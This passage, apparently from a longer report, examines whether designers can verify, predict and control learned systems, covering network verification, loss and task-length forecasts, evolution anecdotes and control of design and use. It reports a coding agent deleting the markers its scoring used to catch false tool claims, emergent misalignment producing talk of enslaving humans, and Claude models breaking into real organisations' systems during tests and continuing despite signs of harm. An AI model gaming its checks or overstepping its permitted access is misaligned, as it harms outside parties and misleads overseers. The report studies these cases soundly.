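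The argument is weakest where it moves from simulating a program to carrying it out. A laptop with no connection to the dam could simulate W without opening a floodgate. The definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires the strategy to permit everything harmless. A machine sealed in a room forever would do no harm through its outputs, but it would not count as contained under this definition. Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that such a machine is useless, which is a fair objection to the sealed room but doesn't amount to saying that safety is impossible.

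They also concede that people run billions of ordinary programs every day and are confident, for all practical purposes, that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, even without proof. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

### Three ways round the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program, however long the program runs. Designers can instead accept a checker that is not always right, covers only some programs, or covers only a limited running time.

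One way is to limit the running time. If a program must finish within a million steps, a checker can run it on a given input for that many steps and observe what it does. Many safety-critical programs have to answer in a fraction of a second anyway. But a finite run can still be far too long to check. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, which a laptop can run through in moments, and one with six states that runs for more than 10^36534 steps.

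Another is to build only designs that people can prove safe. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully verifiable and controllable. He sets such cases aside to study the hardest one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that whoever solves that case can handle the easier ones. That is a sensible research strategy, but the easier cases may be solvable even if the hardest one is not.

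Restricting a system's design also limits what it can do. Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. The loss is easier to measure in image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues include some that were trained to be easy to verify. The most accurate of these got 85 per cent of small test pictures right, while ordinary networks get well over 90 per cent. For 60 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the network's answer was right and that slight changes to the pixels would not alter it.

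Finally, a checker may reject safe programs. It outputs "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise, and the designer treats "unknown" as a rejection. A crude version would reject any program containing an instruction to open floodgates. It would never approve a dangerous program, but it would also reject the software needed to run the dam.

Such a checker is less useful the more safe programs it rejects. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, answers "unknown" whenever its rough calculations can't settle a property. In the main part of the competition it proved 544 properties, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. A designer who relied on SuperSimple would have refused more than 1,400 cases that α,β-CROWN could have cleared.

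### Checking a fixed network

A network with frozen weights performs the same fixed series of calculations on every input, so it always stops, and the halting problem does not arise. The halting problem can return if the network works as an agent that writes and runs its own programs, unless the designer limits how long they run. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the task, which is to show that no input in a bounded set leads a given network to any of a set of unsafe outputs.

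The set may contain infinitely many inputs, but the checker doesn't have to try them one by one. The faulty braking network is small enough to show why. It adds the cyclist's nearness and the road's wetness to get a sum s. Its brake pressure is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ is s, and h₂ is s − 1, or 0 if s − 1 is negative. Suppose the designer wants to prove that the pressure never exceeds 1.

- If s is at most 1, then h₂ is 0 and the pressure is s, which is at most 1.
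- If s is more than 1, then h₂ is s − 1 and the pressure is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1.

Two cases cover every combination of cyclist and rain, so the property holds. They also show that, with a cyclist as close as possible, the fault begins as soon as the wetness passes 0.5, at which point the pressure falls below 0.5.

The unit h₂ is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have 2ⁿ cases. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, so each network could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

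Their method, Reluplex, looks for an input that would break the property, repairing inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it several times without success. Often, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle all the others.

The system used 45 such networks in place of a table of more than two gigabytes. Previous certification had involved 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead and approaching. It also found an input on which one network gave advice it should not have, and it ran out of time on another property.

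A proof is limited by the property people choose to check. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but people then judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was wrong. Proofs about advice also do not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move.

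### How hard the checking is

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone with the right evidence can quickly verify a "yes". "Does this network have an unsafe input?" is in NP because anyone given such an input can confirm that it is unsafe by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

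The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The puzzle is to find values for the variables that satisfy every condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network can check this condition by computing t = a + b + (1 − c) and then outputting 1 − ReLU(1 − t). If a and b are 0 and c is 1, then t is 0 and the output is 0. Otherwise t is at least 1 and the output is 1.

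With one such piece per condition, the outputs add up to the number of conditions exactly when the variables satisfy all of them. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. So a fast method for deciding whether a network can reach a given output would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Many computer scientists assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that such logic problems need exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave another refutation, found by a Claude model and formalised in the proof language Lean. Its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n.

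The claim that checking networks must take exponential time in the worst case has lost its support where it rested on the hypothesis. Checking networks is still NP-complete, because that result only compares the difficulty of problems and does not rely on the hypothesis. It is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a fast method (the P versus NP question).

None of this makes verification faster today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A better method for 3-SAT would also not automatically give a better method for verifying networks, because the proof by Katz and colleagues turns 3-SAT problems into network verification problems, not the reverse.

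Worst cases can also be rare. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### What verifiers can handle today

Networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was VGGNet16, an image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties the organisers set for it. There has also been clear progress on the collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex needed more than four days of computing to prove a single property for 41 of them, and could not finish the other four. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

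A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On three road-sign networks with at most 1.8 million weights, the tools proved none of 45 properties, although the winner found counterexamples to 36. On another set of 60 questions, which the proposer chose partly because they were hard, the winner settled 38.

Most of these proofs concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one input will not change the network's answer. A proof that a network will still recognize a stop sign in one photograph after any slight alteration does not cover other photographs. Broader guarantees exist mainly for small control networks with few inputs. The competition had 12 questions about safety across a controller's whole range of states, on networks with at most a few thousand weights, and three tools answered all of them.

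The verifiers can be wrong, too. The winner gave one incorrect answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Verifiers often treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold on the actual machine. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI system, Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the tool.

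Little can yet be proved about language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, so a checker that treats the model as a black box cannot try them all. Methods that examine the model's internals have made some early progress. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for individual attention layers, the parts that control which words influence which, in GPT-2. That model has 124 million weights, while Qwen3-32B has more than 250 times as many.

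It can also be hard to specify what to prove. "Never advise a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above" translates easily into numbers, but "never give harmful medical advice" does not. The competition's attempt at a requirement about language used a tiny network that classifies sentences after a language model has converted them into lists of numbers. One version had to recognise when a user was asking whether they were talking to a machine. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting numbers, and the tools had to prove that the network would classify every point in the box correctly. They proved it for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers only the rewordings that fall inside the box, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

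## How well evolved programs and neural networks have been predicted in practice

Proofs cover only a small part of what learned systems do, so designers mostly rely on experience and judgement to predict how a new system will behave. Some recorded their predictions beforehand, and others remembered theirs well enough to compare them with what happened. These comparisons are the best evidence on whether designers can predict the behaviour of real black-box systems, which step 2 of the argument against delegation denies.

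### Surprises in digital evolution

People who work with evolutionary algorithms have long swapped stories about searches that went wrong in amusing ways. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, sent a call for such stories to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they sorted into four categories:

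- scoring rules that did not measure what the researcher wanted
- bugs in a simulator or game that the evolved programs exploited
- legitimate solutions that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible
- resemblances to living things, such as simulated soft creatures that evolved opposing pairs of muscles

Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures, made of blocks, that would jump as high as possible. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced tall towers that scored well without moving. So he changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better without jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its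 foot off the ground and toppled over head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot, and gentle braking scored well. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs were braking so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store. Because of this bug, the stored number rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000, and zero force earned a perfect score.

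Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run faster, and so copied themselves faster. In one experiment, he wanted to keep the copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

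Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms began performing the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of copying slowly during the test and surviving to copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. None of these organisms could intend to deceive anyone. They evolved this behavior because the test removed organisms that copied quickly while being tested, so the fast copiers that survived were those that had been slow during the test.

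Evolved solutions can also exceed expectations without exploiting a loophole. Cully and colleagues searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

In most of these cases the researcher correctly predicted that the scores would rise, but not what would produce the high scores. A prediction about an outcome is useful only if it is the outcome people care about, which for Krcah was jumping.

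The collection cannot show how often evolution surprises people, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned. The 90 submissions would represent a surprise rate of 9 per cent if they came from 1,000 runs, but less than one in 10,000 if they came from a million. Lehman and colleagues also picked the best stories and relied on the experimenters' accounts of what they had expected. They describe such surprises as common and widespread, which is plausible because more than 50 researchers contributed similar experiences. The collection also leaves out any surprises that nobody noticed, which would make surprises seem rarer than they are.

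### Thompson's circuit

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He scored each version of the circuit by how well it told a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly.

Thompson had hoped for that result, but Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, the circuit got worse. The disconnected parts had apparently been affecting it through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

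Even with the complete wiring diagram, an engineer would have made Thompson's mistake of expecting the design to work on another chip of the same model. The laboratory tests did not reveal the problem because they all used the same chip at the same temperature. Testing in a colder room or on a second chip would have exposed it quickly. Software on an ordinary computer rarely depends on such physical effects.

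### Evolved code that people can read

Language models have made evolved programs much easier to inspect. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. A language model receives programs from a database and proposes changes to them.
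3. The evaluator runs and scores the changed programs.
4. The highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database for the next round.

The loop is the same as in Matthias's maze, but a language model now makes the changes instead of random flips. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that these changes respect the syntax of the code and draw on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice. The evolved programs can span many files. Open versions soon followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two newer systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, from February and March 2026.

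The resulting programs are ordinary source code, so a programmer or another language model can often read them. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes GeoEvolve, a system in which one agent reads the evolved code and its scores and lists the geographical knowledge that seems to be missing or misapplied, which nobody could have done with Thompson's circuit.

Readable programs can still exploit a scoring rule. GenProg, an older system that repairs software by evolution, once made a faulty sorting program pass its tests by having it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a 2025 system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. When its designers scored it on reducing false claims about having used its tools, one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring used to detect such claims. The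 designers could trace this in the code, which is an advantage over a network's weights, but they had to inspect the code to find it.

Predicting what an evolved program will do matters less when people can check its results independently. A mathematician who uses AlphaEvolve to find a better geometric construction can verify the construction without knowing how the program found it. When a program steers a car, people can't check each steering command before the car carries it out.

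### Forecasting a network's loss

The most successful forecasts about neural networks concern their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 25 per cent has a loss of 1.39.

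Loss falls in a regular way as networks grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that loss is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of weights and α is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have a loss 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, times as high. A company can therefore train several small networks, estimate α, and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

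The practical effects of that loss are harder to forecast. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* said that people can predict the loss, but lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki hopes that developers will use loss to compare models and agree on shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

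Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old trend from February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 over the next nine months, while the new rate gives about 0.12.

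There are several possible explanations for the shape of the curve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator gw thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the record may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

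If gw is right, the break in the trend is compatible with the scaling rule. The rule forecasts the loss of a network of a given size trained by a given method, but not when a company will find a better method or buy more computers. A forecast for a particular date therefore also requires predicting what people will do.

### From loss to ability

Loss also leaves out much of what designers want to know. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement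 learning.

Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress over almost three years could not be seen from the loss alone. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the best models have improved by 14 points a year since models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same loss still gain on this index about half as fast as the best open models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

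Loss can also show a break when capability measures do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about why the 2026 break appears in OpenAI's loss but not in two capability indices. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Designers cannot tell from any measure of general ability which new abilities to expect. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but this forecast would not help anyone prepare for a specific ability.

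### Forecasting task length

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. It had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a recent acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

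By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. The measurement behind this revision was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks and the model could already do most of them.

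In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's original guess and far below the revised one. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks, but extending the trend with a small adjustment seems to have given a better prediction than the larger correction.

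Such forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Over one year, doubling every 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3, while doubling every 110 days multiplies it by 10. Forecasts can also be too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not.

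The trend also holds for verifiable tasks such as coding, rather than for all tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A designer who extrapolated from coding to tasks that require more judgement would have overestimated the models.

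### Consistent and erratic errors

A time horizon is a statistical prediction, so an operator cannot use it to know which tasks a model will fail. METR's older test had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time.

Some researchers try to predict success task by task. Zhou and colleagues argued in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by some of the same researchers, rated tasks on 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities they demand. These ratings predicted success better than methods that learned directly from the tasks' wording, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. But if a model solves a task on some attempts and not others, even a perfect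 rating of the task does not reveal which attempts will fail.

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error is of this erratic kind. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

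Suppose two coding models each fail one software test in ten. Model A always passes the same nine tests and always fails the tenth. Model B fails each test at random on a tenth of its attempts. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1, averaged over the tests.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
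| **Model B** | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

An operator who has tested model A thoroughly can avoid using it for the task it always fails. The operator of model B can predict only how often it will fail, but can reduce failures by running it several times and comparing the results.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes relevant to safety. In all of these settings, models behaved more erratically on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

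Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the result. So Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This is stronger evidence that long chains of reasoning and action are associated with erratic failure even when the question is the same, but it does not show that length causes the failure.

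The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. A model can also score as more incoherent simply because it fails less. One that passes a single test 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, while one that passes it 50 per cent of the time has 0.5.

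Averaging reduces erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A hospital could use this method by asking a model for 32 diagnoses and combining them, but it doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated, such as a self-driving car's decision to brake.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals were not seriously wrong for those tasks. They worry that if designers reward the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error will dominate as models improve. Krcah did reward the wrong thing, and the creatures toppled over on purpose-built poles because toppling earned the highest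 score.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

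Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone cannot explain the change, and it mattered whether the assistant in the examples was misleading the user.

The evidence that this result was a surprise is better than the evidence for most of the evolution anecdotes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a survey, taken before publication, in which experts found the result highly unexpected. The timing matters because many results look obvious once people know them.

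Researchers have since made some progress in predicting the effect, which is uneven. A fine-tuned model may give alarming answers to one question and normal answers to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning from the activations that test questions produced beforehand. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the model the narrow task equally well and left it clearly better aligned elsewhere.

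This helps a designer who already suspects emergent misalignment and knows which questions to ask. Before 2025, a designer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code would have had little reason to ask it about ruling the world.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth in September and revised the explanation of the others.

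Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and outside systems installed it.
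- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into other parties' systems, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

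The designers had assumed the tests were sealed off, and no prediction about the models could have corrected that mistake. But they had also made assumptions about how the models would behave. In July Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation, at least as a full account, and said it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote.

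Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. The company had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, but its pre-release tests had not shown that the behaviour could be this severe.

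The incidents don't fit neatly into either of Hägele and colleagues' categories. The models worked towards their assigned goals for about 10 to 34 hours, which is hardly random behaviour. But chance still affected the outcome. The research model stopped during the real incident but continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. So once people knew which situation to test, they could roughly predict how often a model would act harmfully. That prediction may not hold for real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

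According to Anthropic, correctly sealed tests would have prevented these four incidents, but similar incidents can happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

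Unlike the collectors of evolution anecdotes, Anthropic searched systematically for further cases. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. Most of the scanned transcripts came from situations unlike the incidents, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate. Before the incidents, none of Anthropic's tests used a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks other gaps in its testing probably remain.

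## Whether designers keep control of what they cannot predict

Nobody at Anthropic predicted that Mythos 5 would upload a malicious package to a public repository. But the company's staff had trained the model and decided to test it without its usual safeguards. According to step 3 of the argument against delegation, they did not control the model because they could not predict it. Whether that is right depends on what they were supposed to control.

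### The act, the design and the use

A person controls something if they can change it by their own decision and know enough to get the change they want. The people who build or use a learned system may have this kind of control over:

- a single act, such as a car braking for a particular shadow
- the design, including the training data, the reward and any fixed limits on the system's behaviour
- the use, which means whether anyone runs the system, where and for how long

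The owner of an unleashed dog that bites a jogger did not control the bite, though a leash would have made that possible. But the owner trained the dog and chose to let it loose on a path full of joggers. If the dog had bitten people before, most of us would blame the owner, whether or not anyone could have predicted that particular bite. We would blame the owner much less if the dog had been gentle for ten years. So control over use supports blame only if the owner has some idea of the risk. That requires a statistical prediction of how likely the dog is to bite, but not an action-level prediction of each bite.

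Parents have less control over use than dog owners do. They have to send a child to school, and they ought to give up control over individual acts as the child grows. Their responsibility also shrinks, because the child gradually takes it over. A lift never takes over its manufacturer's responsibility in this way. The comparison with parents therefore shows that people can be responsible for acts they do not control, but it does not show that a maker's responsibility shrinks as a machine learns.

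Matthias describes two Mars rovers that fall into holes. A technician on Earth steers the first by radio through a sandstorm, and each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. At one centimetre a second, a rover would travel 24 metres between filming a hole and receiving the order to stop. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for this loss and that society bears it. The second rover steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. When it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that nobody ordered it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sensible and correctly written.

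The technician was already too far away to control the rover's individual actions, so learning did not take that control from anyone. Engineers controlled the design of both rovers. For the second, they assumed that ground that looks alike is equally easy to cross, and they could have looked for exceptions on Earth. Mission planners controlled the rovers' use by choosing where to land.

In Matthias's example, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on floor 34 for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. He is right about prediction, but the manufacturer could have prevented the long wait with a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learned software recommends.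 The building's owner could also have kept one of the sixteen lifts on an ordinary program.

In these cases, step 3 is true of single acts but not of the design or the use. However, controlling a design helps little if the designer doesn't know what it will produce. Krcah had complete control over the scoring rule for his jumping creatures, but it produced poles that toppled over instead of jumping.

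### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that makers could lose control over a machine's use as well. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that people can always intervene in the operation of a machine they made. His main example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

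Wiener explained that such programs score each possible move by factors such as pieces won and mobility, which is how freely the pieces can move. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weight of each factor to fit the games it won. Suppose move A wins a piece but reduces mobility by 4, while move B wins no pieces and increases mobility by 1. If a piece has a weight of 6 and mobility a weight of 1, A scores 6 − 4 = 2 and B scores 1, so the program plays A. If learning raises the weight of mobility to 2, A scores 6 − 8 = −2 and B scores 2, so the program plays B, although nobody instructed it to change its choice.

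Wiener concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He did not think a switch solved the problem, because people also need information about when to use it. He compared people without that information to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. In his example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum production can stop it at any time, but may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

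Speed makes this worse, since a machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and not a "colorful imitation of it". He expected learning machines to be used in nuclear war, and to learn from war games because nobody could survive enough real wars to train them. If the rules for winning the game did not match the country's real aims, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

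Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the checkers program, and his reply appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

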